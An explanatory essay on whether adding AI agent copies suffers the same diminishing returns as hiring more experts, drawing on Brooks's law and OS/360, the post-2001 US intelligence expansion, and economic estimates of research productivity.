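# Running more AI copies versus hiring more experts: diminishing returns in human organisations and in teams of AI agents

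## Adding analysts and adding copies: the comparison and its terms

An organisation that wanted more expert analysis used to have to hire more experts, but it can now also run more software. Anyone with enough computing power can run a trained AI model many times at once, and each running session is a copy (or instance) of the model. A copy that works on a task over many steps, with tools such as a search engine or a code editor, is an agent. Several agents working on one task are an agent team, which many writers call a swarm. The product page for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale in late 2026, advertises a lead agent that can coordinate "hundreds or even more than a thousand subagents".

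Economists call the extra output from one more worker the marginal return. In human organisations it tends to fall as the staff grows. If it stays high as AI copies are added, a laboratory or a government can buy almost unlimited expertise, but if it falls the way it does in a large ministry, a million copies may produce little more than a thousand.

### The argument from human organisations

The sceptical case is short enough to write out in full:

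1. Human organisations that do expert work get less from each person they add.
2. Copies of a model are also workers that an organisation adds in parallel.
3. So an organisation that adds copies will get less from each of them too.

The comparison between groups of people and groups of machines began optimistically. In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "collective superintelligence" made up of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system. According to the chapter summary in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide from the same year, such a system suits work that splits into parallel parts, and it can be improved by adding members or organising them better. Bostrom also thought software had advantages over people in a collective, because its owner can copy it at will, the copies can share goals, and some kinds of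 software could share memories.

François Chollet, who created the Keras deep-learning library, drew the opposite lesson in a 2017 essay against the "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI will improve AI in a runaway loop. Chollet's main example was science, where physics, the essay argued, advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century, even though science constantly builds on its own results. Researchers need ever longer training and work in ever narrower fields, and the parts of a system become harder to coordinate as they improve. The technology writer Ramez Naam is a current proponent of this view, and *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) treats parallel agents as one more input with diminishing returns. Another sceptical essay, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), criticises the optimists'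 use of the comparison, arguing that human groups are collectively stupid as well as collectively clever, so humanity's successes are little guide to how crowds of agents will perform.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered Chollet within weeks in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The reply concedes much of Chollet's argument about people. Its best example is a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, beat thousands of opponents who coordinated in an online forum under four chess masters. Yudkowsky attributes the result to the slowness of speech between brains. He adds that every newborn human starts learning from nothing, whereas what software has learned can be copied.

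Both sides agree that adding people brings diminishing returns, but they disagree about why, and the step from the first two premises to the conclusion depends on the reason. If returns fall because humans are slow to train and slow to talk, the fact that copies also work "in parallel" does not show that their returns will fall too. If returns fall because of how the work is structured, replacing people with copies will not help much. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't settle this for the teams that companies now run, because it concerns a single unified mind. Copies don't need years of upbringing and training, but agents in a team still have to coordinate. Each holds only a partial picture of the task, and *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that they exchange messages in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous.

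### What one more worker costs

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often a little shorter than a word. Providers charge by the token, so the cost of a copy is the number of tokens it uses times their price. Anthropic charges $8 for each million tokens that Claude Fable 5.2 reads and $40 for each million it writes. A copy that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 costs $12. Each additional copy that uses the same number of tokens costs another $12, so a hundred copies cost $1,200.

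An agency that wants a hundred more analysts has to find and train them, which takes time from the analysts it already has. If the expertise is scarce, it must offer each further recruit more, and it will probably have to raise the pay of existing staff to match. The marginal cost of hiring therefore rises as the marginal return falls. Briefing a new copy of an AI model is nearly free. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for text that its system has already processed and stored, a fortieth of the normal reading price, so a 100,000-token briefing costs 80 cents the first time and about two cents for each copy that reads it afterwards.

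Cost does not always rise in proportion to the number of copies. It depends on the number of tokens used, and agents that talk to each other use more. Mieczkowski and colleagues gave programming jobs to teams of up to five agents. On jobs whose steps mostly depended on one another, the teams used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent, more than the number of agents in even the largest team, and finished only 1.13 times as fast. The list price per token has also sometimes risen with the length of a request. In 2025 Anthropic charged twice as much per input token for requests to its Sonnet models that ran beyond 200,000 tokens.

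The more serious bend comes when computing capacity runs short. Copies run on graphics processors (GPUs), and *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rents rose during 2026 while token prices plunged. In November, paid token use grew 79% over the previous month and the average price fell 39%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Yet the cloud company Nebius had just raised its hourly rates for four GPU models by 17 to 21%, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026). The shortage is uneven. Brokers told The Information that some start-ups were quietly trying to pass on capacity they had over-ordered (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*).

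The cost of adding copies depends on who is buying them. A customer who wants a thousand copies pays the list price, which has been falling, partly because of a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic that Phillips thinks leaves the industry's costs above its income. A laboratory that wants ten million copies is large enough to bid up the rent it pays for chips, much as the agency bids up salaries. It also cannot use the processors running those copies to train its next model.

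The low price of agents also changes what diminishing returns imply. An organisation stops adding workers when the next one costs more than it contributes. That point comes early with analysts on six-figure salaries, but with agents at $12 a job it can come very late, when each extra agent adds almost nothing. The total gain from all the agents added by then may still be large.

### More work, faster work, harder work

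*Superintelligence 5* illustrates different meanings of "better" with a baker, who can bake more cakes, bake a cake faster, or bake better cakes. Adding workers can help with any of these, but the gain per added worker differs greatly among them.

If a thousand contracts each need a separate summary, a thousand copies can do one each without waiting for one another, and their output is close to a thousand times that of one copy. Returns on such work are near-linear for people too, apart from the costs of hiring. But if a minister needs one report by Friday, extra workers help only as far as the report splits into parts, and somebody has to combine the parts. The guide gives the example of searching online for a single fact. A person who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would be only a little faster than one.

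Returns from adding workers can be worst on harder tasks. The crowd that played Kasparov had plenty of labour but nobody who saw as far ahead as he did. More workers help with a hard problem if each has some small independent chance of solving it. With a 1% chance per attempt, a hundred attempts succeed at least once 63% of the time, and five hundred succeed 99% of the time. If the chance per attempt is zero, adding copies doesn't help. Even when an attempt succeeds, someone must recognise the right answer among hundreds of wrong ones. Checking whether a result is correct, called verification, is easy for a formal proof and hard for a judgement about another country's intentions.

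A lot of disagreement about agent teams comes from confusing these gains. A company that uses a thousand agents to clear its backlog of small software faults has shown that it can do more work, which is very little evidence that a thousand agents can do what one cannot. Doing work faster and doing harder work are difficult to distinguish at the extreme, since a small team can't realistically do a project that would take it twenty-five years.

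### OS/360 and Brooks's law

That figure comes from the most famous account of human workers getting in one another's way. In the 1960s IBM built OS/360, the operating system for its new System/360 computers. Frederick Brooks managed the project during its design phase, and over 1,000 programmers were working on it when he stepped in, according to the Computer History Museum's *Fred Brooks, IBM engineer*. *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975) gives a peak of over 1,000 people, including writers, clerks and machine operators, and puts the whole effort from 1963 to 1966 at about 5,000 person-years. The system was late, took more memory than planned, cost several times the estimate, and did not perform well until several releases later.

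Brooks particularly blames himself for having 150 programmers write the system's specifications instead of the ten good people on the architecture team. The ten could have finished in ten months, three months over schedule. The programmers' manager promised to deliver on time, and the programmers would otherwise have had nothing to do in the meantime. They also finished three months late, the specifications were worse, and Brooks estimates that their incoherence added a year to debugging.

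The book's explanation starts from the man-month of its title. A project's cost is proportional to people multiplied by months, but its progress is not. People and months are interchangeable only when workers don't need to communicate, as in picking cotton. When each step must wait for the one before, adding people doesn't speed up the work. Brooks's example is pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are assigned to it. Most software projects fall between these extremes, and each new worker adds to the work of training and communication. Every newcomer needs full training, so training grows in proportion to the number of staff. If everyone must communicate with everyone else to coordinate, n workers have n(n−1)/2 channels between them, or 45 for 10 people and 4,950 for 100.

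Organisations avoid most pairwise links by using a hierarchy. In a reporting tree of 100 people, everyone except the head has one link upward, which makes 99 links instead of 4,950. Brooks thought the tree was necessary but called it "a barely passable approximation" to how information has to travel, because people on different branches need to know what the others have changed. The OS/360 project tried to solve this by giving every programmer a copy of all its documents. Within six months the set was about five feet thick, and each programmer had to file about 150 pages of changes by hand every day. The project then moved to microfiche.

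In Brooks's example, three people have four months to do twelve person-months of work, with a milestone due at the end of each month, but they take two months to reach the first milestone. If only that first part was misjudged, nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager needs four and a half people and adds two. One of the original three spends the next month training them, which leaves only two people doing planned work. At the end of that month, seven person-months remain, plus the extra effort of dividing a three-way job five ways and testing how the parts fit. Five people have one month to do this, so the job will be about as late as if the manager had added nobody. This leads to Brooks's law, which he introduces with the words "oversimplifying outrageously": "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

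Most of the trouble in this example disappears if the two newcomers are copies that are useful from the first hour and need no colleague's time. Five workers then have two full months, or ten person-months, for the nine person-months of work that remain. The spare person-month can go to dividing the job again and to the extra tests, though it might not be enough. In this illustration, then, the law holds mainly because newcomers need training. The 150 programmers wrote bad specifications for a different reason. The work needed a few minds that agreed with each other, and copying does not make 150 agents agree on a design.

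Brooks still thought IBM needed the thousand people on OS/360 rather than a small team, even though the large team was inefficient. He calculated that 200 people would have taken 25 years, even if people and months were interchangeable. Ten excellent programmers would have taken ten years, even on generous assumptions about their talent and the communication they would save. According to IBM's own history, the System/360 set the company on a path to dominate the industry for two decades.

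### Why the next worker adds less

OS/360 mixed several causes of diminishing returns, and they need separate names because copying affects them differently.

Quality dilution is the fall in average ability when an organisation has to hire beyond the best people available. The fall can be large, since Brooks cites tests in which the best of a group of experienced programmers was about ten times as productive as the worst. A thousand copies of one model all have the same ability, so adding copies does not lower the average. Onboarding is the time newcomers and their teachers spend before the newcomers are useful. For copies, it shrinks to the time taken to read a briefing, at least where someone has written down what a newcomer needs to know.

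Communication is the largest part of coordination overhead, the effort that goes into dividing work, talking, waiting and merging results instead of doing the task. Brooks reports figures from nine large IBM systems: programmers produced about 10,000 instructions a year where the parts interacted very little, 5,000 with some interaction and 1,500 with a lot. These figures don't measure communication alone, since systems with many interactions are also harder to write, and Brooks admits that he cannot separate cause from effect in similar data from Bell Laboratories. Teams of agents also lose time to coordination. When Mieczkowski and colleagues let agents choose their own subtasks, the median team took longer than a single agent (a speed-up of 0.88). With subtasks assigned in advance, the median speed-up was 1.36.

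Some of that loss was duplication, which happens when two workers do the same thing or undo each other's work. The agents edited the same file at the same moment, or rewrote one that a teammate had already finished. Human researchers duplicate each other's work by accident or because they are racing. Duplication is also a risk with copies of one model because, given the same instructions, they will probably start with the same idea.

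Diverging incentives arise when workers pursue their own targets at the expense of the whole. Each OS/360 team had a limit on the main memory its program could occupy, but nobody had set a limit on disk accesses. Teams that ran over the memory limit split their programs into pieces and fetched them from disk as needed. When the project's performance simulator began to work, it showed one of the compilers handling five statements a minute. Copies have no careers to protect, and Bostrom expected duplicates to share goals, but an agent given a narrow, badly chosen target could still meet it at the expense of the whole.

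Correlated error is the tendency of workers to make the same mistakes, which limits how many mistakes pooling their answers can correct. Suppose eleven analysts each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 92% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right 70% of the time, no more often than a single analyst. Copies of an AI share their training, so correlated error may well be a bigger problem for them than for a mixed group of people.

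The other causes, which lie in the work and its surroundings, are serial steps, scarce complementary inputs and the depletion of easy problems. Serial steps must follow one another. Complementary inputs are what workers need besides labour, such as laboratory equipment, computing time for experiments or access to secret sources. Even Yudkowsky, who expects a great deal from faster minds, guesses that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might speed up progress only fiftyfold, since their experiments would still take time and computing power. Easy problems also run out. A graphene researcher commenting on *Superintelligence 5* recalls that the field's first, Nobel-winning experiments involved putting a flake of graphene on a base and attaching a few wires. Some years later, a publishable result meant stacking flawless sheets with an insulator between them, placing wires in exact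 positions and then destroying the base underneath. Copies would face the same list of experiments, and if they worked faster they would reach the hard ones sooner.

### Two formulas for the loss

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, gives the limit that serial steps impose. If s is the serial fraction, the share of a job that workers cannot divide, then N workers finish it faster than one by a factor of

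$$S(N) = \frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{N}}$$

In a 100-hour job with a serial fraction of 5%, five hours of the work cannot be shared. A hundred workers finish the other 95 hours in 57 minutes, so the whole job takes 5.95 hours, a 16.8-fold speed-up. A thousand workers reach 19.6-fold, and no number of workers gives more than 20-fold. With a serial fraction of one half, the limit is twofold.

The formula ignores coordination, so it gives a best case. Mieczkowski and colleagues tested it on three models, using sets of twenty programming subtasks that were mostly independent, half chained together or mostly chained together. As the formula predicts, speed-ups were largest on the mostly independent sets and smallest on the mostly chained ones, but even on the mostly independent sets two of the three models stayed clearly below the limit. AI teams can get round the limit by making each worker faster,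 an option that human organisations largely lack. Anthropic sells a mode of Claude Fable 5.2 that runs at up to 2.5 times the normal speed for twice the price, which speeds up the serial work as well as the shared work.

Economists who study research use a looser measure. They assume that N parallel workers count as N^λ times the effort of one, where λ (lambda) is the duplication exponent. No effort is lost when λ = 1, and they call the loss at lower values "stepping on toes". At λ = 0.5, ten times the workers give about 3.2 times the effort, and an organisation has to quadruple its staff to double its effort. The table shows the two formulas alongside the channel counts.

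| Workers | Channels if all must talk | Links in a reporting tree | Speed-up with a 5% serial fraction | Effective effort at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 | 16.8 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 999 | 19.6 | 31.6 |

In the last two columns, Amdahl's law gives higher values at first but then levels off, while a power of N keeps growing, ever more slowly, as workers are added. The choice between them hardly matters for a hundred agents, but for a million, Amdahl's law gives 20 and the power of N gives 1,000. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* challenges the usual economic models of research on this point, because they allow for diminishing returns but still assume that society can use any number of researchers at once. There may instead be a parallelisation ceiling, the most research effort that current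 tools and methods can absorb at one time. Once research reached that ceiling, further copies would be of no use until better tools raised it.

An estimate of λ also depends on the organisations behind the data, because it combines all their sources of loss into a single number. If those organisations were human, some of the loss may come from weaker recruits and months of training. Applying the estimate to AI copies would then build these hiring losses into the forecast.

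## US intelligence analysis after 2001

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the United States enlarged its intelligence agencies quickly. In *Top Secret America*, a two-year investigation for the Washington Post, Priest and Arkin (2010) concluded that the Bush administration and Congress gave agencies more money than they could responsibly spend. The expansion covered more than a dozen organisations, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). In 2004 Congress created a Director of National Intelligence, whose office (ODNI) was supposed to coordinate them all.

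### Money and staff

The US government published total intelligence budgets of $26.6 billion for 1997 and $26.7 billion for 1998, but none for 1999 to 2004, the period in which the expansion began, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Spending Trends* (2024). For 2010 it reported $53.1 billion for the national intelligence programme and $27 billion for military intelligence. It's unclear whether the 1990s totals include military intelligence. Before adjusting for inflation, total spending tripled between 1998 and 2010 if they do, and the national programme doubled if they don't. Priest and Arkin's figure, two and a half times the level of the day before the attacks, is between the two. The combined budget for 2025 was $101.1 billion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Budget Data*. After adjusting for inflation, that is somewhat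 less than in 2010.

Most of this money did not pay for analysis. Thomas Fingar, a former head of analysis at ODNI, puts the workforce at roughly 100,000 people, about a fifth of them analysts, in *Analysis in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2011). In 2007 he gave the number of analysts as 18,000, according to ODNI's *Transcripts from the 2007 Analytic Transformation Symposium* (2007). No comparable figure exists for 2001. According to an ODNI speech, *Transforming Intelligence* (2006), the office had no comprehensive way to tell how many analysts there were or what they knew until it built a staff database. A clearer comparison is the DIA, which grew from 7,500 employees in 2002 to 16,500 in 2010, though not all of them were analysts.

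James Clapper, the nominee for Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence in July 2010 that the agencies had been ordered to cut one employee in five after the Cold War. After the September 11 attacks they had to expand again quickly, and the fastest way was to use contractors. Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, said that contractors made up 28 to 30% of the workforce and that she understood each cost nearly twice as much as a government employee.

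### Many beginners, few mentors

Fingar told the symposium that by 2007 half the workforce had less than five years' experience. His colleague Michael Wertheimer gave a similar figure to AFCEA, a defence and intelligence association, and added that half of the remaining analysts were within five years of retirement. That left about a quarter of the workforce to manage and teach the rest. *A Few Knowledgeable Men* (The American Interest, 2012) reported that beginners still made up more than half the workforce that year, and called it probably the least experienced analytic workforce since 1947.

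The WMD Commission, the official inquiry into US intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, described the same shortage of mentors in its chapter *Analysis* (2005). It traced the shortage to the 1990s, when the number of analysts fell by more than a third and many of the best left because they could easily find other jobs. The commission also found "egregious examples of poor tradecraft". Some analysts cited evidence for a conclusion without noting that it supported the opposite conclusion equally well. The most damaging weakness was failing to admit when they had too little information for any judgement. Rapid growth cannot fully explain these failings, because the commission was largely investigating the agencies' errors about Iraq, which came soon after a decade of cuts.

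Most of this evidence points to onboarding, the cause of Brooks's law, and much less of it to quality dilution. Priest and Arkin report that a typical new analyst knew very little about Iraq, Iran, Afghanistan or Pakistan and was not fluent in their languages. Such a recruit may have been as able as the veterans were at the same age but needed several years to learn. The best sign of dilution is that the Department of Homeland Security could not find nearly enough qualified people for its intelligence unit. Nobody seems to have compared the ability of new and earlier recruits.

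Copies of a capable model would remove most of both problems, but they would still lack knowledge that nobody had written down. Fingar argues that analysts are useful partly because they know what a particular official already knows and is trying to achieve, which they learn by working close to that official. And if the model understood Yemeni politics poorly, every copy would too, and they would have no experienced analyst to correct them.

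### Duplicate work and competing analysis

Priest and Arkin counted at least 263 organisations that the government created or reorganised in response to the attacks. Fifty-one federal organisations and military commands, in 15 cities, were tracking the flow of money to and from terrorist networks. Most of them did not know about the others' work, and no agency was in charge. When Fingar's staff at ODNI began to collect every finished piece of analysis, they found that six or eight agencies had written about some topics and none had covered others. Some reports exactly repeated several others that had appeared four days earlier.

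This duplication also took people away from work that nobody else was doing. The Army's 902nd Military Intelligence Group was responsible for counterintelligence investigations inside the Army. Its commander had shifted its focus to terrorist affiliations across the United States, which the Department of Homeland Security and 106 FBI task forces were already studying in depth. Information about the increasingly strange behaviour of Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, did not reach the group before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009.

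Clapper conceded that there was waste, but he defended some of the overlap at his Senate hearing: "One man's duplication is another man's competitive analysis." The WMD Commission criticised much else but wanted to keep the separate analytic units because they encouraged different viewpoints. It singled out as especially valuable on Libya a CIA team that writes speculative papers, sometimes against the conventional wisdom. Before resigning as Director of National Intelligence in May 2010, Dennis Blair told the Post that much apparent redundancy was "tailored intelligence" for different customers. Fingar had put off cutting overlapping units because, until his office knew which ones were redundant, a cut might have left the government with only one source of advice on a critical issue. He accepts that the delay also preserved unnecessary duplication.

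A Los Angeles Times (2010) editorial replied that Clapper's point was valid in some contexts, but that the Post had described operational overlaps. Competing analyses catch errors only if the analysts reason independently and somebody compares the results. Fifty-one offices that mostly don't know about one another are not competing in this sense. Several readers of the reports complained that agencies rewrote the same facts, and eight agencies that do this do not provide eight separate opinions. The WMD Commission found that analysts had difficulty stating their assumptions, and that some failed to correct earlier reports on which colleagues then relied. Under those conditions, several agencies can repeat one mistake and appear to confirm it.

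AI copies with shared files could check whether a report already existed before writing another. That would prevent accidental duplication, but analysts and agencies also had reasons to duplicate work. The commission found that agencies often rewarded analysts for the number of pieces they wrote, and Fingar described officials who worried about their budgets if a joint report did not carry their agency's logo. An agency that wanted its own report on terrorist finance could just as easily order one from its own AI copies.

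Identical copies would be a poor source of competing analysis because they tend to make the same errors. If eight copies read the same files and agreed, their agreement would be worth little more than one opinion. Wertheimer warned the 2007 symposium about this danger in people, comparing a government's idea of perfect collaboration to the Borg, the collective mind in *Star Trek*. "It was their unanimity of thought that brought them down," he said. An agency could instead use several different models, but its workers would then no longer be identical. It could also order some copies to argue the opposite case, but this may not expose an assumption that every copy shares.

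Growth also let the agencies cover more subjects. After the Cold War, and especially after 2001, officials wanted analysis of infectious disease, energy politics and global finance as well as foreign armies. The first specialist on a neglected country probably adds far more than a ninth analyst of Iraq. When Fingar commissioned an assessment of Peru, some agencies had nobody working on it. AI copies are well suited to filling such gaps, because one can study Peru while another independently studies Chad. Fingar's list of uncovered topics suggests that human agencies left gaps even with ample money, because they often assigned new staff to subjects that already had analysts.

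### Secrecy and divided responsibility

On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian, tried to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit. US agencies already had fragments of the name of a person in Yemen, a mention of a Nigerian radical who had travelled there, and a report that a Nigerian father feared for his son, who had disappeared in Yemen. The National Counterterrorism Center, which was supposed to connect such clues, reviewed at least 5,000 pieces of terrorism-related data a day, and its analysts had to switch between databases to search them. Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that "everyone had the dots to connect", but that he had not made clear who had primary responsibility. The center's director, who had about 300 analysts, asked for more.

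Secrecy made the clues harder to combine. Priest and Arkin describe dozens of databases on networks that could not interact, and an officer whose orders forbade him to tell his four-star commander about a programme. Former intelligence officers told them that the CIA had raised the classification of some information so that the center's staff could not see it. Each new office added another boundary for information to cross, but such barriers existed before the growth. The WMD Commission lists several inquiries going back to 1976, including the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, that had already blamed poor coordination and resistance to sharing information.

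AI copies could help a great deal with reading incoming material. If each of the center's 5,000 daily items were 1,000 tokens long, reading them all would cost $40 at the list price of Claude Fable 5.2. Copies could search all the items for matching names several times a day. The NSA alone stored 1.7 billion communications a day in 2010, and no agency had enough analysts and translators for what it collected.

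Much of the improvement, though, would come from the shared files. Human analysts with one searchable database would also have had a better chance of stopping Abdulmutallab. The barriers to sharing files exist partly to protect sources, and a copy that could read everything would be an attractive target for a foreign spy. A government might therefore restrict each copy to certain files, as it restricts people. The copies would then miss the same connections the human analysts missed, because each would have different information even though their abilities were the same.

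### The readers' attention

Priest and Arkin reported in the Washington Post that analysts published about 50,000 reports a year, "a volume so large that many are routinely ignored". They don't say how many went unread, and ODNI did not know exactly how many the agencies issued. While trying to find out, ODNI's chief of analysis discovered 60 classified websites that were supposed to have closed because they weren't useful. Fingar's 2007 collection captured about 80 pieces a day, which would be about 29,000 a year, so the Post's total is best treated as an estimate.

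Fifty thousand reports a year is 137 a day, which would take more than eleven hours to read at five minutes each. No official needed all of them, but someone had to choose which ones to read. Some senior officials ignored the reports on their computers and relied on personal briefers, who usually drew on their own agency's analysis. ODNI responded with another publication, a daily online newspaper for which 22 people selected the best material. Even the president received intelligence on terrorism through three channels, which the WMD Commission found "clogged with trivia". One reason was that officials passed information upwards to protect themselves from later blame.

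Analysts had too much to read as well. A 1994 study found that they spent two hours a day scanning 200 to 300 documents for something worth writing about. The WMD Commission estimated that by 2005, properly monitoring new data would take a typical analyst the whole working day. One Iraq analyst was under so much pressure to write that he left his daily intelligence reading to a junior colleague with no expertise in Iraqi weapons.

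AI copies could take over most of the analysts' reading, but a president would have the same number of hours whether twenty thousand analysts or twenty million copies were writing reports. If reports became easier to produce, more would probably be waiting to be read. Once officials have no reading time left, another report is useful only if it replaces a worse one. A copy could help as a briefer, since it could read all 137 daily reports instead of favouring one agency's. But it would then decide what the official never saw, and the official could check that choice only by reading the reports.

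### Why nobody can calculate the return

No one ever measured the quality of the agencies' output well enough to compute a marginal return. The agencies could count their reports, at least roughly, but not how often those reports were right or improved a decision. In 2007 Wertheimer was still promising to measure, for the first time, how many people requested each document. The WMD Commission found that the CIA staff who evaluated the agency's products lacked resources and prestige. John Vines, a retired general who reviewed the Pentagon's most sensitive programmes, told the Post that "we consequently can't effectively assess whether it is making us more safe". Fingar calls his own judgements about whether his reforms worked "largely subjective and impressionistic". Forecasting tournaments later run for the intelligence agencies scored predictions against events but did not cover these reports.

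The public record also overrepresents failures, because missed plots are reported while good warnings may stay secret for decades. It is good evidence of where effort was lost, but it cannot be used to estimate λ. Nobody knows whether the last thousand analysts hired added half as much as the first thousand, or almost nothing.

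## The growing research workforce

Nobody scored the intelligence agencies' reports well enough to compute a return, but economists can measure some results of research, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the corn harvested from an acre. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared such results with the number of people working to improve them, and found that American research needs ever more researchers to keep progress at the same pace.

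### Output per researcher

They divided the rate of progress by the number of researchers. For the whole US economy, they measured progress as the growth of total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. To estimate the number of researchers, they divided research spending by the average earnings of men with a college degree, which gives the number of people the money could have hired. According to the 2017 working-paper version, that number rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth fell by a little less than half. Growth per researcher therefore fell 41-fold, or about 5% a year. At that rate, the country had to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same speed.

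A national total could mislead, because the number of researchers might grow as an economy adds new products even if the number per product stays constant. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for narrower fields. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, but by 2014 the research effort behind each doubling was 18 times as large.

| Field | Period | Change in research effort | Change in progress per researcher |
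|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | × 23 | ÷ 41 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | × 18 | ÷ 18 |
| Corn, research on seeds only | 1969–2009 | × 23 | ÷ 52 |
| Corn, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | × 5.3 | ÷ 12 |
| Cotton, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | × 1.7 | × 1.7 |
| Cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | × 14 | ÷ 4.8 |

The size of the decline in research productivity depends on what counts as research. For the chip industry, other ways of counting gave falls of between 8-fold and 26-fold. For cotton, including research on pesticides and herbicides turns a fall into a rise. In cancer research, productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell steeply. Each published clinical trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one by 2006.

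### Two losses in one equation

Economists usually describe the growth of ideas with an equation that Charles Jones, one of the study's authors, introduced in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta \, S^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

A is the level of technology, or the stock of ideas, and dA/dt is the amount it rises per year. S is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. λ is the duplication exponent, and β measures how much harder further progress becomes as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, θ·S^λ·A^(−β).

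Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives duplication as the basic reason why researchers working in parallel waste effort and λ falls below 1. A second team that writes the same paper adds almost nothing, whereas a second identical factory doubles the output of goods.

If β is above 0, progress gets harder, even for one researcher working alone, because earlier researchers have found the easier ideas. With β = 0, a constant staff could keep technology growing by the same percentage forever. With β = 1, the same staff adds the same absolute amount each year, so the percentage growth shrinks. With β above 1, the absolute amount shrinks too.

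Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, which attributes the whole decline to β. On that assumption, β is 0.2 for chips and more than 3 for the economy. A β of 0.2 means that after each doubling of chip density, the industry needs about 15% more researchers to achieve the next one as quickly. A β of 3 means that after its productivity doubles, an economy needs eight times as many researchers to double it again as quickly. Each doubling of chip density made the next only slightly harder, but density doubled more than twenty times, so chips needed 18 times the research effort.

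The same data would fit a lower λ. Suppose a country's research staff quadruples over 35 years while its technology doubles, and growth stays at 2% a year. Growth per researcher then falls to a quarter of its starting level. If λ = 1 and β = 2, the larger staff multiplies growth by four, and the greater difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by four. If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, both factors are two instead of four. Any other pair in which λ is half of β also fits the data exactly, because steady growth determines only the ratio between them.

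The two pairs give very different forecasts if the country then makes its research workforce a hundred times as large by adding AI copies as able as its researchers, and keeps it at that size.

| | λ = 1, β = 2 | λ = 0.5, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate just after the increase | 200% a year | 20% a year |
| Time until technology doubles | 9 months | 5 years |
| Time until it reaches ten times its old level | 25 years | 45 years |
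| Growth rate at that point | 2% a year | 2% a year |

In both cases, the hundredfold workforce raises technology to ten times its old level before growth falls back to 2%. The ratio of λ to β determines the size of this increase, but the time it takes also depends on λ itself. Forecasts of automated AI research, such as Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), use a version of the same equation.

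### Estimates of λ for people

To separate λ from β, economists need periods in which the number of researchers grew at different rates. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, point out that the equation has three unknowns, so fitting it takes at least three periods of data on researchers and growth, and more if the data are noisy. They often found that no measure of research effort fitted the data significantly better than λ = 0, which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference. That result is almost certainly due to poor measurement. In computer chess, for example, a count of researchers could include only the few people working on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software, and the first group can grow much faster than the second. Chess programs also improve because their developers have more computing power for experiments,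 which a count of people leaves out.

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates of λ that range from 0.10 to 0.85. Those from one study, by Porter and Stern, run from 0.20 to 0.85, depending partly on how it treats ideas that spread between countries. Three older studies of American patents give 0.12 to 0.34. Doubling the number of researchers raises their joint output by 7% if λ is 0.10 and by 80% if it is 0.85. The gap grows with the number of workers. A million copies would produce about four times the output of one researcher at the low end of the range and about 126,000 times at the high end.

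According to Erdil and colleagues, a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves (2020) found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs. Pooling many studies reduces random error, but it can't correct a flaw that the studies share. Many of them count patents, for instance, and a change in patent law can change the number of patents while the number of researchers stays the same, which would make λ look too low. Bloom and colleagues saw no consensus on the right value and noted that Michael Kremer had considered a λ above 1, since researchers can benefit from having more colleagues.

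They also expected λ to be lower over a short period than over a long one. A country that doubles its research in a single year will probably get more duplicated projects and weaker recruits than one that does so over twenty years. A laboratory could add a million AI copies in an afternoon, so it would need the short-run value. That value is harder to find in the historical record because almost all the human data come from slow growth.

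AI copies also allow an experiment that would be impractical with people. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined research problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Every group would start with the same stock of ideas, so differences in progress would mostly reflect λ.

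### Weaker recruits

Hiring more researchers may bring diminishing returns partly because their average ability falls as the workforce grows. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the number of American researchers rose about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, while their average ability fell by 49%. If so, six times as many people supplied only about three times as much research ability.

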